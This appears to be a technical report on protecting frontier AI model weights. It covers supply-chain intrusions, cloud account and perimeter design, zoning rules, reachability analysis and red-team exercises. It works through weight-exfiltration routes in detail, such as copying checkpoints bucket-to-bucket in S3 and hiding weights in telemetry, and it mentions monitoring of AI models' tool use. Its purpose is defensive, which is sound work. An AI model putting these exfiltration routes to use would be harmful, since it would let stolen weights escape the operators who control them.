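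Attackers can get in even through a security tool. LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to different AI models, used the scanner Trivy in its build pipeline to look for known flaws. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, says attackers hijacked the scanner and used it to publish two malicious LiteLLM releases in March 2026, after someone had failed to fully revoke one credential. Mercor, an AI company that recruits contractors to help train models, confirmed an incident tied to those releases. It declined to say whether anyone had taken customer data, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*.

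Deployment tools can give an attacker more access than in any of these cases. The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026) relays Google's account of an attack on an unnamed company. Malware from a compromised package stole a developer's GitHub token. The attackers used the token to search the build system for secrets and found an account that could obtain temporary credentials for the company's deployment role in Amazon's cloud. That role could create other roles, so the attackers used it to make themselves administrators less than 72 hours after the token theft. They then copied files and shut down production servers. Making the credentials temporary gave little protection because the attackers could use them to create longer-lasting access.

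### OpenAI's changes in August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes changes to the environments where the company trains and tests models. OpenAI removed "potentially vulnerable shared services" and reduced *standing privileges*, the rights that an account holds even when nobody needs them. It now requires stronger isolation for workloads that run model-written code and for software that a model's output could compromise.

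New network controls should prevent an attacker who compromises one workload or supporting service from using it alone to reach the internet or other internal networks. These controls go further than the list of allowed destinations that OpenAI described in 2024. That list has to include the package proxy, so it can't prevent misuse of the proxy. OpenAI is also investing in automated tests in which its own models continuously attack these boundaries in simulation.

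OpenAI reports that the changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the July incident, it stopped research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. In mid-August, many workloads for Astra, a model it had not yet released, had yet to move to the stricter environment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the July incident specifically, but in its own post it names the incident as one of two developments that made the work more urgent.

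OpenAI had only started to implement some of the requirements. It doesn't name the services it removed or report results from the automated tests, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the clusters have become.

### Five rules for the example facility

A monitoring tool can run as a separate instance in each zone. CISA told Orion's customers to use a cloud copy to monitor only that cloud, and to give on-premises copies no cloud accounts. The example facility could put a separate collector in each of the computing, hardware-control and facility zones, with credentials for that zone only. The collectors would send readings to a dashboard in the management zone that has no credentials for those zones. An attacker who reached the dashboard from the notebook server could then falsify graphs but not connect to a BMC. Leak notices, which can turn off racks, should come from a separate small server.

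This rule limits what an attacker can do with stolen credentials, but it doesn't stop a bad update. If the operator had installed five copies of Orion, all five could have received the same backdoor. Separate copies also give little protection if one administrator account controls them all.

**Connections start from the more sensitive side.** GPU nodes can send their readings to the collector, so they don't need to accept connections from it. The rule is less useful for tools that issue commands, because a node that requests work from the scheduler will still run whatever job it gets back. The Orion backdoor also opened connections from inside its victims' networks, so the operator also has to block outgoing traffic.

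**One-way telemetry.** *Telemetry*, the stream of readings and logs that machines report, only flows out of the monitored zone. One-way hardware can enforce this rule with a link that physically cannot carry data back. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* argues that such hardware protects even obsolete equipment that nobody can patch. Waterfall sells this hardware, but the argument is sound for attacks that arrive over that link.

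Theft in the permitted direction is a different matter. Suppose each of a SuperPOD's 576 servers sends 500 readings of 20 bytes every ten seconds:

576 × 500 × 20 bytes / 10 seconds = 576 KB per second

An attacker who disguised weights as readings could send the 500 GB rounded copy of the checkpoint in about ten days without increasing the volume of traffic. That is about 50 GB a day, or fifty times the cap on conduit H, which carries researchers' results. The collector should therefore check that readings are plausible numbers and send only summaries out of the facility.

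**Signed artifacts.** An *artifact* is the finished package that a build produces. GPU nodes in the example facility already install only signed packages, but Orion's customers did the same and it didn't protect them. A signature shows who published a package, and the blog Adventures in Nodeland points out that it can't show whether that person controlled their own account. SolarWinds now builds its software in three environments with separate credentials and compares the results. The example facility could use two environments, with a separate signing server that signs a package only if both results match. An attacker would then have to compromise both environments or get malicious code into the source. Getting two builds to match exactly can take a lot of work, so a small company might start by moving the signing key off the build runner.

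**A runner should serve only one zone.** The example facility's build runner breaks this rule by accepting researchers' code over conduit C, downloading from the internet over D and supplying every GPU node over E. E is meant to carry packages to the nodes, but an HTTPS request can also carry data from the nodes to the runner. A malicious job could upload a checkpoint to a compromised runner, which could then send it to an internet site over D, bypassing the cap on conduit H.

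Splitting the runner into three machines closes the route:

- A test runner executes any proposed change. It has no keys and no connection to the GPU nodes.
- A release runner builds only code that a second person has approved. It gets outside packages from a checked internal copy and has no internet access.
- A package store gives signed files to the GPU nodes, refuses uploads from them and cannot open connections to other machines.

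An attacker who controls a researcher's laptop could still run code on the test runner, but would need a second person's approval to get it onto the GPU nodes. The test and release runners need separate caches, or a malicious test could leave a file for the release runner to pick up, much as happened at TanStack. The operator should also erase each runner after every job.

### Duplicated work and slower patches

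Separate tools take more work to maintain. Suppose a facility runs four tools in each of five zones, and each copy needs three hours of updates a month. The 20 copies take 60 hours, compared with 12 hours for four shared tools. A large laboratory may be able to manage the extra work, but a small company might skip updates and leave old, vulnerable software in its most sensitive zones. CISA recommended installing Orion updates within 48 hours, which is hard in a zone without internet access if staff have to check each update and carry it in.

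In *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, the UK's NCSC, which published the guidance with CISA and other agencies, accepts that organizations with limited resources may not be able to do everything at once. Ginter, in *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, highlights the document's advice to keep the equipment most exposed to the internet the most up to date. Following that advice, the example facility would update the package cache and test runner first, and the BMC collector could wait a little longer.

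Patching quickly also conflicts with the waiting period OpenAI introduced after the Axios incident. Researchers found a malicious release of the Tensorlake software kit about 11 minutes after its publication in October 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). Even a one-day wait would have kept it off a company's build runners. That wait would not have stopped the Orion backdoor, which stayed hidden for months. A reasonable policy would delay routine updates by several days and let a named person approve urgent security fixes sooner.

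The best argument for sharing tools across zones is that it helps detect attacks. An attacker who moves through four zones may leave only one odd log entry in each, which four separate teams could easily dismiss. After its sensors at the edge of agencies' networks missed the SolarWinds intrusion, CISA concluded that it needed to see more of what happened inside those networks. OpenAI's August changes include central monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring requires about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

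Shared tools can also make it easier to clean up after an attack. Stolen credentials may work for weeks or months after a malicious package is gone, the security company CloudSEK warns in Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*. A company that runs 20 separate copies of its tools has more credentials to find and replace than one that shares a single set, although each credential gives access to less.

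A company can share a log store between zones at fairly low risk if the store only receives data and has no credentials for the machines that send it. The store still needs protection, since logs can contain secrets and an attacker would like to erase them. Configuration managers and deployment tools are the most dangerous to share because they can run commands wherever they have an agent. An operator who can separate only a few tools should start with the ones that can change the GPU nodes, the BMCs or the facility controls.

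## Whether cloud accounts and virtual networks are enough

A company that rents machines in a public cloud, as OpenAI did on Azure in 2024, separates its zones with settings in the provider's software rather than with the switches and cables it could use in its own buildings. Cloud providers also offer storage and most other services through interfaces on the public internet, where anyone with a valid credential can try to use them from anywhere. Firewalls between the company's machines don't block those requests.

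### What each boundary stops

| Boundary | AWS (Amazon) | Google Cloud | Azure (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | Organization | Organization | Tenant and its management groups |
| Account | Account | Project | Subscription |
| Virtual network | VPC | VPC network | Virtual network (VNet) |
| Private endpoint | VPC endpoint | Private Google Access, Private Service Connect | Private endpoint |
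| Service perimeter | Data perimeter, assembled from several policies | VPC Service Controls | Network security perimeter |

An *organization* contains all of a company's accounts and lets the company set rules for them centrally. An *account* separates its systems from those in other accounts, because identities in one account normally can't use anything in another without permission. This limits the damage from a stolen credential, unless the credential has permissions in several accounts.

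A *virtual network* is a private range of addresses with its own routes and firewall rules. It can keep outsiders from connecting to the GPU nodes, but the provider's object storage is outside it. A *private endpoint* gives machines in the virtual network a private route to services like this, similar to the links OpenAI used for its storage.

Adding a private route to a storage account doesn't close the public one. In Azure, customers block public connections separately, with the storage account's firewall, according to Microsoft's *Use private endpoints for Azure Storage*. Microsoft's *Implement private endpoints for storage accounts* describes a team that disables public access only after checking that every client can use the private route. If a team forgets this last step, anyone with a working credential can still reach its checkpoints over the public route.

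A *service perimeter* restricts requests to the provider's services, including requests over the public interface. AWS's *Perimeter overview* expresses the aim as a formula:

access allowed ⇒ trusted identity ∧ trusted resource ∧ expected network

AWS should allow a request only if all three conditions on the right are true. Even then, the identity needs permission for the particular action.

### A theft that bypasses the training network

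Suppose the example facility moves to AWS and keeps its checkpoints in a *bucket*, a container in AWS's object store, S3. Malware on a researcher's laptop steals a credential for a role that can read checkpoints and write to any bucket. The attacker has set up a bucket in their own AWS account that accepts files from this role.

From their own computer, the attacker uses S3's public interface to copy a checkpoint into that bucket. AWS's *CopyObject* limits a single copy to 5 GB, so a 2 TB checkpoint would take at least 400 requests. S3 moves the data within its own systems, and no packet crosses the training network. An output limit on that network would have no effect, and the attacker wouldn't need to shrink the file first.

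AWS denies any request that no policy allows, and an explicit denial in any applicable policy overrides every permission (AWS, 2025). AWS calls organization-wide rules for identities *service control policies* (SCPs) and those for resources *resource control policies* (RCPs). The table applies some typical policies to the copy and to a simpler theft in which the attacker downloads the checkpoint.

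| Policy | Condition | Copy to attacker's bucket | Download to attacker's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity policy on the role | May read checkpoints and write to any bucket | Allows | Allows |
| SCP | Only the company's resources | Blocks the write | No effect |
| SCP | Only from the company's networks | Blocks | Blocks |
| RCP | Only the company's identities | No effect | No effect |
| Bucket policy | Only from the training network | Blocks the read | Blocks |
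| Endpoint policy on the training network | Only the company's identities and resources | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The RCP has no effect because the stolen role belongs to the company. The endpoint policy covers only requests that pass through the training network's endpoint, and these don't. Only the network conditions block both thefts.

AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* says that within one account, permission from either the identity policy or the bucket policy is normally enough to grant access. Researchers left out of the bucket policy can therefore still reach the bucket if their identity policy allows it, so the company has to add an explicit denial to keep them out. If it encrypts checkpoints through AWS's key service, it can also deny the researchers' role permission to decrypt them.

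If the attacker sent the requests from the laptop itself while it was connected to the company's VPN, they would pass the SCP's network check. The copy would still fail because the destination belongs to someone outside the company, but the download would succeed unless the bucket policy allows only the training network. AWS's *Perimeter implementation* describes a similar problem, in which a laptop saves data while on the corporate network, then joins public Wi-Fi and uploads it to a personal bucket. AWS suggests virtual desktops for companies that can't accept this risk.

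Endpoint policies help against a different attack, in which a malicious job on a GPU node reads a checkpoint from the file system and uploads it to a bucket in the attacker's own AWS account, using a key from that account. The company's SCPs and RCPs don't apply because neither the key nor the bucket belongs to the company, but the endpoint policy can block the upload. AWS warns against a policy that only requires the identity and the resource to belong to the same organization. The attacker's key and bucket would meet that requirement, so the policy has to name the company's organization.

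An endpoint also handles only requests for its own Region, one of AWS's geographical areas. If the network has another route out, a job could bypass the endpoint by uploading to a bucket in another Region, so the operator still has to restrict outbound traffic.

### Gaps in the perimeters

If the bucket is inside Google's perimeter, Google Cloud blocks both thefts by default, because it refuses copies to a bucket outside the perimeter and rejects stolen credentials used from unauthorized networks. But the perimeter doesn't cover other companies' services, so a job with unrestricted internet access could send weights to one of those. Google also offers *perimeter bridges*, which allow access in both directions. If an operator uses one to let training jobs read research data, research projects get equal access to whatever the bridge covers on the training side. Separate rules for incoming and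 outgoing requests are safer than a bridge.

Microsoft made its network security perimeter generally available for storage accounts in September 2025 (TJ, 2025, *Protect your Storage accounts using network security perimeter*). It starts in a transition mode, which falls back on the storage account's existing rules if no perimeter rule allows a connection. An account that was open to the internet can therefore stay open, and Microsoft urges customers to switch to enforced mode quickly. Even in enforced mode, the perimeter doesn't restrict traffic through private endpoints. If an attacker takes over a notebook server that connects through one, the company has to rely on permissions to protect the checkpoints.

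Perimeters cover object storage better than the fast file systems that training jobs mount. Google Cloud's *Supported products and limitations* excludes reads and writes over the file-sharing protocols NFS and SMB from perimeter protection for at least one storage product. Azure blocks both protocols for storage accounts inside its perimeter and doesn't support its own backup service there. A company that keeps checkpoints on a mounted file system still has to deal with forged user IDs and overly broad client rules, as it would on its own premises.

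An attacker with sufficient rights can also get data past a perimeter by sharing a disk snapshot with an outside account. AWS's resource condition doesn't prevent this because the snapshot belongs to the company. AWS advises denying the sharing action to everyone except, if necessary, one privileged identity.

### An account layout for frontier training

AWS has published templates that build NIST's four supercomputer zones in its cloud. The templates give each zone its own part of one virtual network, with firewall rules between the login, head and compute nodes. A research group gets sensible network rules without much work, but an administrator of the account that owns the network could change the rules for all four zones.

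For a frontier model, separate accounts would make that mistake or betrayal less damaging. One possible layout is:

| Account | Contents | Access from other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Organization policies and billing | None |
| Weights | Checkpoint and release buckets, promotion server | Training jobs use their own project's checkpoints; serving systems read their own models |
| Training | GPU nodes, scheduler, fast file system | Researchers submit jobs and collect size-limited results |
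| Research | Notebooks, small development clusters | None |
| Shared services | Package store, dashboards | Other accounts fetch packages and send readings |
| Logs | Records from every account | Other accounts add records but can't read or delete them |

In AWS, each role has a *trust policy* that lists who may use it. The trust policies in the weights account would list the roles of training jobs and serving systems, but no role that a researcher can use from a laptop. The credential in the worked example could then not read a checkpoint, and the attacker would have to submit a job instead. The company could keep the encryption keys in another account with different administrators.

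The layout takes work to maintain. Researchers would have to switch roles during the day, and someone would have to approve each new connection between accounts. A small company could start by separating the weights, the logs and the management account from everything else.

### How these boundaries have failed

The Capital One breach of 2019 is a well-known example of the problem. According to the US criminal complaint, an intruder used a misconfigured web firewall to obtain credentials for a role in the bank's cloud environment, then used the role to copy data from storage. Capital One said the breach affected about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. Some of the requests came through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses, according to the complaint. A rule that allowed the role to be used only from the bank's own networks would probably have blocked those requests.

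Attackers can now move very quickly once they have a credential. TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* describes a case reported by the security company Sysdig, in which an intruder found credentials in public buckets in November 2025. The intruder became an administrator within eight minutes and used 19 different identities. Security staff could hardly have investigated an alert in that time, so stopping the intruder required policies that blocked the requests automatically.

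**Trust between accounts.** The attackers who became AWS administrators after the nx package was compromised in 2025 exploited a trust relationship with an outside company. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the victim's AWS account accepted identities confirmed by GitHub through OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) recommends this method for build pipelines because it replaces permanent keys with temporary credentials. The method is still sound, but the AWS role it gives access to must have narrow permissions.

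Attackers also create their own trust relationships. AWS's *What the March 2026 Threat Technique Catalog update means* says the catalog's new entries come from incidents AWS has handled. One entry covers editing trust policies to admit outside identities, according to AWS News' summary of the same title (2026). In the layout above, an attacker who could edit the training role's trust policy could use that role from an unrelated account and keep access after the company replaced the stolen credential.

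**Leaving the organization.** AWS's *CIRT insights* describes attackers who take over an account and remove it from the company's organization. The organization's policies no longer apply to it, and the central logs stop receiving its events. In the worked example, both SCPs would stop applying. The bucket policy would remain, but an attacker with administrator rights over the account could edit it. AWS recommends an SCP that prevents accounts from leaving, which takes little effort to add. Since May 2026, the management account automatically receives an event when an account joins or leaves, according to AWS (2026).

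According to AWS's documentation, service control policies (SCPs) don't affect users and roles in the management account, so a company should keep ordinary servers out of it. Datadog found that 14% of organizations ran servers in their management account, up from 9% a year earlier. A monitoring or deployment server there would be a particularly dangerous link between accounts, because it could reach all the others.

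*Network peering*, which joins two virtual networks so that their machines can reach each other at private addresses, creates a similar risk. Suppose an operator peers the research and training networks so that notebooks can reach one package server, but allows traffic between the full address ranges. A compromised notebook could then try to connect to every GPU node. AWS doesn't forward traffic from one peered network through a second into a third, but an attacker who controls a proxy in the second network can. A private endpoint for the package server alone would avoid both problems.

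Few companies enforce perimeters across all their accounts. Datadog found some form of data perimeter at 55% of the AWS customers it examined, up from 40% in 2025, but only 2.3% used service control policies (SCPs) for it and 0.4% used resource control policies (RCPs). The 55% is a generous count, because Datadog included any policy containing one of a dozen or so relevant conditions. The sample consists of Datadog's customers, and leading AI companies may do better.

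### The provider as a common point of failure

Supporters of cloud boundaries can point out that most of these failures came from customers' settings. AWS says that attackers who remove accounts from organizations don't exploit a flaw in its services. A large provider also checks requests uniformly, so one organization policy can cover thousands of buckets. A company with its own data center has to keep many switches and servers consistent. Google lets customers test a perimeter in a dry-run mode that records violations without blocking them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense rates Google's perimeter as "significant" protection against the abuse of stolen accounts, though this is an assessment of the feature rather than a count of attacks stopped.

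The provider's logs are another advantage, since they record requests that never pass through the company's network. But AWS doesn't log reads of individual stored objects by default, so a company has to turn on that logging for the buckets that hold weights.

Critics worry because the same few administrators may control every account and the same provider software checks every request. A flaw in that software, or a stolen signing key like the one Storm-0558 used against Microsoft's customers, could give an attacker access to accounts that look completely separate. Perimeters also have exceptions for the provider. AWS's SCPs, for example, don't apply to the identities that its own services use, because services such as logging need access to customers' resources.

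Encryption keys held outside the cloud would protect stored checkpoints from a compromised provider, but not the weights in a running GPU node's memory. *Confidential computing*, which uses hardware to keep the host out of a machine's memory, is meant to help protect those weights, but the customer then has to trust the chip maker's design.

For a company that mainly fears criminals, separate cloud accounts with an enforced perimeter are probably enough, and likely better than a private data center with a small security team. A company that expects state attackers has stronger reasons to doubt this setup. In 2024, RAND doubted that standard cloud services could meet even its SL4.

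### Rented bare-metal clusters

AI companies also rent whole clusters from specialist GPU providers. On *bare metal*, the customer's operating system runs directly on the servers, without the virtualization layer that cloud providers normally use to separate customers. AWS says it is responsible for that layer, along with buildings, hardware and managed services such as its key management service. Customers secure their machines, storage permissions and cluster settings.

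A bare-metal customer usually has to do more of this work itself. It may have to set up its own sign-in system, firewalls, scheduler, storage permissions and logs, and the provider may have no equivalent of an organization policy to catch mistakes. But if the rented storage has no public interface, the copy request in the worked example has no endpoint to reach. The cluster then resembles a private data center where someone else controls physical access.

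The provider may still control the BMCs, the switches that separate customers, and the firmware that a previous customer could have altered. In 2019, Eclypsium made a harmless change to the BMC firmware of a server it had rented from IBM, returned the server, rented it again and found the change still there. IBM said it would start reinstalling the firmware between customers.

Before moving weights to a rented cluster, a customer should therefore ask:

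- Does the provider reinstall BMC and network-card firmware between customers, and can it prove this?
- Which of its employees can reach the BMCs, and from what devices?
- Do other customers share the compute fabric, the storage servers or the management network?
- Who can read a failed drive before someone destroys it?

A provider that reserves the entire building for one customer removes much of the risk from other customers, but not from its own staff.

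### What would settle the matter

A company can test its own settings fairly easily. Staff could use a real researcher's credential on an outside computer to try to copy a harmless test file from the weights bucket, download it and share a snapshot. They could also try to upload the file from a GPU node with a key from an unrelated account. If any attempt succeeds, the company has a configuration problem to fix before it considers changing providers.

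Such a trial provides little evidence about the provider's own systems. Customers would need independent tests of the access-control software, a count of the employees who can override it, and evidence of how quickly the provider detects misuse by its staff. Large customers could demand this in their contracts. Without it, a company that expects state attackers should assume that anyone who controls a provider can reach all the company's accounts there, and should keep its most valuable weights on hardware it controls.

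## Testing whether the boundaries hold

Trying to copy a harmless file out of a storage bucket tests only one known route, but attackers also look for routes the operator has overlooked. To find those, the operator can compute every route that the facility's own rules allow, and can hire people to try to break in and record how far they get.

### Computing what a laptop can reach

*Reachability analysis* treats each system as a node and each permitted connection as an edge. The calculation starts with a set containing only the laptop, then repeatedly adds every system that something in the set can connect to, until there are no more to add. If the checkpoint storage is in the final set, at least one route leads from the laptop to the weights.

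In the original, unzoned example facility, this takes two rounds:

1. The laptop can connect to the notebook server, scheduler, build runner and monitoring server.
2. Those four can connect to the checkpoint storage, the GPU nodes and the BMC network.

The laptop can therefore reach all seven other systems. Five routes lead to the storage. One goes straight from the notebook server, three go from the scheduler, build runner or monitoring server through the GPU nodes, and the longest goes from the monitoring server through the BMCs and then the GPU nodes.

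Removing the build runner leaves four routes, and an attacker needs only one of them to get the weights. The laptop can still reach every remaining system.

This simple graph assumes that anyone who can connect to a system can take it over. That exaggerates the danger of a dashboard that researchers can only look at, and misses the danger of a password saved in the wrong place. A better model keeps a list of systems the attacker can use and a list of credentials the attacker holds. It applies two rules until neither list grows:

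- An attacker who controls a system gets every credential stored on it.
- An attacker can use another system if the network allows the connection and the attacker holds a credential that system accepts. The credential determines what the attacker can do there.

Suppose the researcher's login can run notebooks, submit jobs and view dashboards, and the monitoring server stores administrator accounts for the GPU nodes and BMCs. Suppose also that an administrator saved the monitoring server's own administrator password in a notebook the researcher can open.

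| Version of the facility | Systems the attacker can use to go further | Routes to the storage |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven connections | 7 of 7 | 5 |
| Build runner removed | 6 of 6 | 4 |
| Build runner removed, credentials required | 4 of 6 | 2 |
| The same, with the saved password | 6 of 6 | 4 |

The firewall rules are the same in the last two rows. The attacker reads the password in the notebook and signs in to the monitoring server over the connection that researchers use for dashboards. From there the attacker can take over GPU nodes as an administrator, and may gain access to checkpoints that this researcher cannot read.

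The graph's edges also have to follow the attacker's progress, which can run against the direction of a connection. In the zoned version of the facility, GPU nodes fetch packages from the build runner, so a compromised runner that can sign packages could attack the nodes without opening a connection to them. A graph built only from firewall rules would leave out this path.

### Tools for whole networks

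Batfish reads the configuration files of routers, switches and firewalls, works out how the devices would forward traffic, and checks whether the network meets requirements such as "no packet from the office reaches a BMC". Engineers can use it to test a change before making it. It supports VXLAN and EVPN, the technologies that keep the SuperPOD's two management networks apart.

*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* reports an early trial of Batfish at two universities, whose network operators knew of no errors. Batfish found 191 violations of its consistency rules. The operators confirmed that 119 caused undesired behavior, and fixed 33. Many of the others were places where the universities had deliberately omitted a backup link. Most of the findings concerned reliability, but one was a failed boundary. Someone had misspelled a filter's name, and because no filter by that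 name existed, the router accepted everything. One department could therefore have diverted other departments' traffic.

Batfish has since become much faster. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, loaded a data-center network of 2,735 devices and ran 100 reachability queries in about five minutes on a laptop. They built the tool, so they have an interest in its reputation, but they also report that engineers often leave the errors it finds unfixed. It always finds errors in networks that have changed over many years, and engineers worry that a repair might break something else.

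For virtual networks in its cloud, AWS has a tool called Tiros. Backes, Bayless and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for AWS-Based Networks*, describe how it translates a customer's network into logic. Its rule for chains of SSH connections is essentially the calculation above:

A reaches C if A can connect to C directly, or if A reaches some B and B reaches C

Tiros sends no packets, so it can't disturb a training run. On 10,000 customer networks from December 2018, the faster of its two main solvers typically took 1.4 seconds. It also handled most artificial networks of 100,000 machines, although one network of 10,000 machines with a huge number of distinct routes took almost an hour. Backes and colleagues don't say how many errors Tiros found.

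Microsoft's SecGuru checks the lists of rules that decide which packets a router or firewall lets through. An engineer writes a requirement, which Microsoft calls a contract, and a solver looks for a packet that breaks it:

permitted by the rules ∧ forbidden by the contract

*Checking Cloud Contracts in Microsoft Azure* (Bjørner and Jayaraman, 2016) gives the example of a contract that customers' machines can't reach the SSH ports of management devices. An AI facility would want nearly the same rule to keep researchers' machines from reaching baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Such a contract holds if no possible packet violates it, which testing with sample traffic can't establish.

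SecGuru ran after every router update and once a day, making more than 40,000 checks a month. While Microsoft was building new data centers, SecGuru raised about one alert a day, typically covering some 16,000 wrongly treated addresses. Bjørner and Jayaraman explain that the contracts rarely changed but the addresses changed often. An AI company that keeps adding racks should expect the same kind of mistake.

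Very large networks need a way to be checked without anyone assembling a complete picture of them. *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) describes checking each router separately against what its place in the design requires. If every router passes, the whole network has the intended properties. Microsoft says its checks cover hundreds of thousands of routers within minutes. They have found faulty hardware and software bugs as well as configuration errors, including some that staff introduced while fixing something else. The method depends on a very regular layout, which a GPU cluster's internal networks probably have but an office network that grew over ten years probably doesn't.

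*Attack-path tools* do for directories what these tools do for networks. BloodHound, the best-known one for Active Directory, collects accounts, groups, computers and permissions into a graph. The edges mean things like "can reset this user's password" or "is an administrator of this machine", and BloodHound searches for the shortest path from an ordinary account to control of the directory. An operator needs both kinds of tool, because the saved password in the example appears in neither firewall rules nor group membership lists, and is missing from the model until someone adds it.

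### What a model leaves out

A model represents patched and unpatched gateways the same way. The operator can partly compensate by running the analysis from each system in turn, assuming an attacker has broken into it through an unknown flaw. The example facility would need eight runs instead of one.

Unrecorded links, such as a researcher's editor tunnel or a misplaced cable, are harder to include because they won't be in any configuration file that Batfish reads. Brown and colleagues say that changes made outside the normal process are common in most networks. They also found that their model's errors came mostly from undocumented device behavior, such as what a router does when its configuration refers to a rule that doesn't exist.

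A snapshot doesn't show sessions that ended before it was taken. If an administrator signs in to a researcher's infected laptop for twenty minutes in the afternoon, a snapshot taken that night won't show the session.

AWS's Reachability Analyzer, which uses Tiros, doesn't support firewall rules based on lists of domain names, according to AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works*. An operator would use these rules to let a cluster reach only approved websites. Backes and colleagues say that the hedge fund Bridgewater uses Tiros to prove that new designs contain no paths for data theft. Such a proof covers only network paths, so it would miss a checkpoint copied directly between S3 buckets.

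Sending real packets between zones can reveal some of what the model misses. An operator could put a small test machine in each zone and have it try to contact the others every night. The zoned example has eight zones, so there are 56 directions to test. These tests would have a good chance of revealing a rule that exists but has no effect, like Cloudflare's in São Paulo.

### Starting with a staff laptop

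In an *assumed-breach exercise*, testers start with an ordinary employee's laptop and account, as if phishing had already worked. This lets them spend most of their time testing the internal boundaries instead of spending weeks trying to get in.

The testers' laptop should have the same software, permissions and open sessions as a real researcher's. A freshly installed laptop has no saved keys or running editor connections, and would make the facility look safer than it is. The testers' target can be a decoy checkpoint, a file of random numbers with the same size and protection as a real one. They try to read it, send it to an outside server, reach a BMC and start a job under someone else's name. A few people must know about the exercise so they can stop it before it damages a training run, but the staff who watch for intruders shouldn't know.

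The testers should work quietly at first, then become noisier until somebody reacts. CISA's teams do this in two phases. If the defenders notice nothing even in the noisy phase, the company has a monitoring problem that new firewalls won't solve.

### CISA's red teams

CISA tests organizations at their request by having a *red team* attack them as real intruders would, and it publishes some of the results. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes one of these assessments, which lasted about three months at a US critical infrastructure organization.

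The team started from the internet with no inside knowledge. It sent phishing emails to 13 people, and one recipient ran two malicious programs, but a protection the team hadn't known about blocked both. The team then found a *web shell*, a hidden page that runs commands on a server, probably left over from an earlier security test. If the team hadn't found it, the organization might have concluded from the failed phishing that it was safe, even though its internal boundaries were weak.

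| Boundary | What got the team across |
|---|---|
| Internet to the buffer zone | The forgotten web shell |
| Buffer zone to internal network | Shared home directories containing 61 private SSH keys and a working password |
| Linux systems to the Windows directory | Open traffic to the directory server, and a certificate file in the same home directories |
| Internal network to six sensitive systems | A root key stored on a configuration manager |
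| Internal network to administrators' workstations | The servers that manage Windows machines |
| Internal network to operational technology | The team found no path |

CISA faults the separation between the buffer zone and the internal network, and between Linux and Windows systems. But the team spread mainly by using stored credentials, as the attackers did in the five company breaches. The home directories belonged to hundreds of users, and the organization had turned off root squashing to accommodate some old systems, so anyone with root access to one web server could read them all. Two of the stolen keys gave root access to hundreds of servers. About two weeks after getting in, the team controlled the directory service.

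An attack-path tool can list the weakness that let the team into the Windows directory. A setting on 42 machines made each one keep the sign-in ticket of any user who connected to it. The team took over one of these machines, forced the directory server to connect to it and used the captured ticket to obtain administrators' password hashes.

Most of the Linux machines had no direct internet access, but this did little to stop the team, which sent its traffic out through an internal proxy that any machine could use.

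The defenders did best at separating the operational technology, though the separation wasn't complete. The team could alter data from the equipment and, according to CISA (2024), also took over a dashboard for it, but never found the network that held the devices themselves. The team also kept access to administrators' workstations for several weeks, hoping that someone would move one to a more sensitive network. It received no signal from such a network, so either nobody moved the machines or the other networks blocked outgoing traffic.

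The organization's security staff had earlier reported the flaw in the web server, but its leaders had put off fixing it. After CISA formally warned the organization about it, staff took the website off the internet but left the server running. They declared an incident a week later. Over the following weeks they cut the assessment team's access to four machines, and noticed its use of the configuration manager because the root key was being used to sign in at unusual times. They then agreed to watch without interfering so that the assessment could continue. They did worse on Windows, where they challenged little of the team's activity and had no alert for unusual directory searches.

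Because CISA's warning set off the search, the assessment gives little evidence of how soon the staff would have noticed on their own. CISA tests that with another type of assessment, SILENTSHIELD, in which the team imitates a state attacker in a long, unannounced operation. CISA began one at a federal agency in early 2023, partly to measure how long intruders could remain.

An earlier CISA report (2023) describes a red team's test of a large organization that CISA considered mature in its security. The team still gained persistent access and moved between several sites far apart. An AI company with clusters in different states shouldn't count the distance between them as a boundary.

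None of these organizations was an AI company, and organizations that request an assessment may differ from those that don't, so the reports are more useful as a list of mistakes to look for than as an estimate of how often attackers succeed.

### How often to test

PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, requires companies that use network separation to protect card data to have testers try to break through it at least once a year and after any change to it. Service providers must do so every six months.

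The SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, is less specific. It adopts a NIST control that requires *exfiltration tests*, in which staff try to get data out, but lets each organization choose how often to run them. For a Weight Enclave, whose safety depends on a hardware limit on outgoing data, the test should measure the limit itself. Staff could send random data for an hour by every permitted route, including results, readings and error messages. If 50 MB gets out, an attacker could remove 1.2 GB a day at that rate, more than the zoned example's 1 GB cap.

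If a faulty rule is equally likely to appear at any time, it stays in place for an average of six months under yearly testing and 12 hours under daily testing, plus the time needed to fix it. Attackers who use AI can exploit such a mistake quickly, as when an intruder became an AWS administrator in eight minutes.

The UK's AI Security Institute measures this ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The simulation has no active defenders, so completing it would show that a model can link the steps, but not that it could keep going while staff cut off its access, as CISA's team had to. The test is better evidence of how fast attackers may move than of whether a monitored facility would stop them.

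AI also makes frequent testing cheaper for defenders, and OpenAI already plans to have its models attack its boundaries continuously in simulation. A reasonable schedule would be:

- reachability checks before every network change and again each night, along with the test packets
- exfiltration tests every month and after any change to an outbound limit
- assumed-breach exercises twice a year, at least one of them without notice to the security staff

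Once someone has written the rules, the nightly checks need little staff time beyond reading the alerts. Brown and colleagues warn that tools can hide real problems among violations nobody cares about. A small company could start with three rules, covering the weights, the BMCs and the administrators' gateway.

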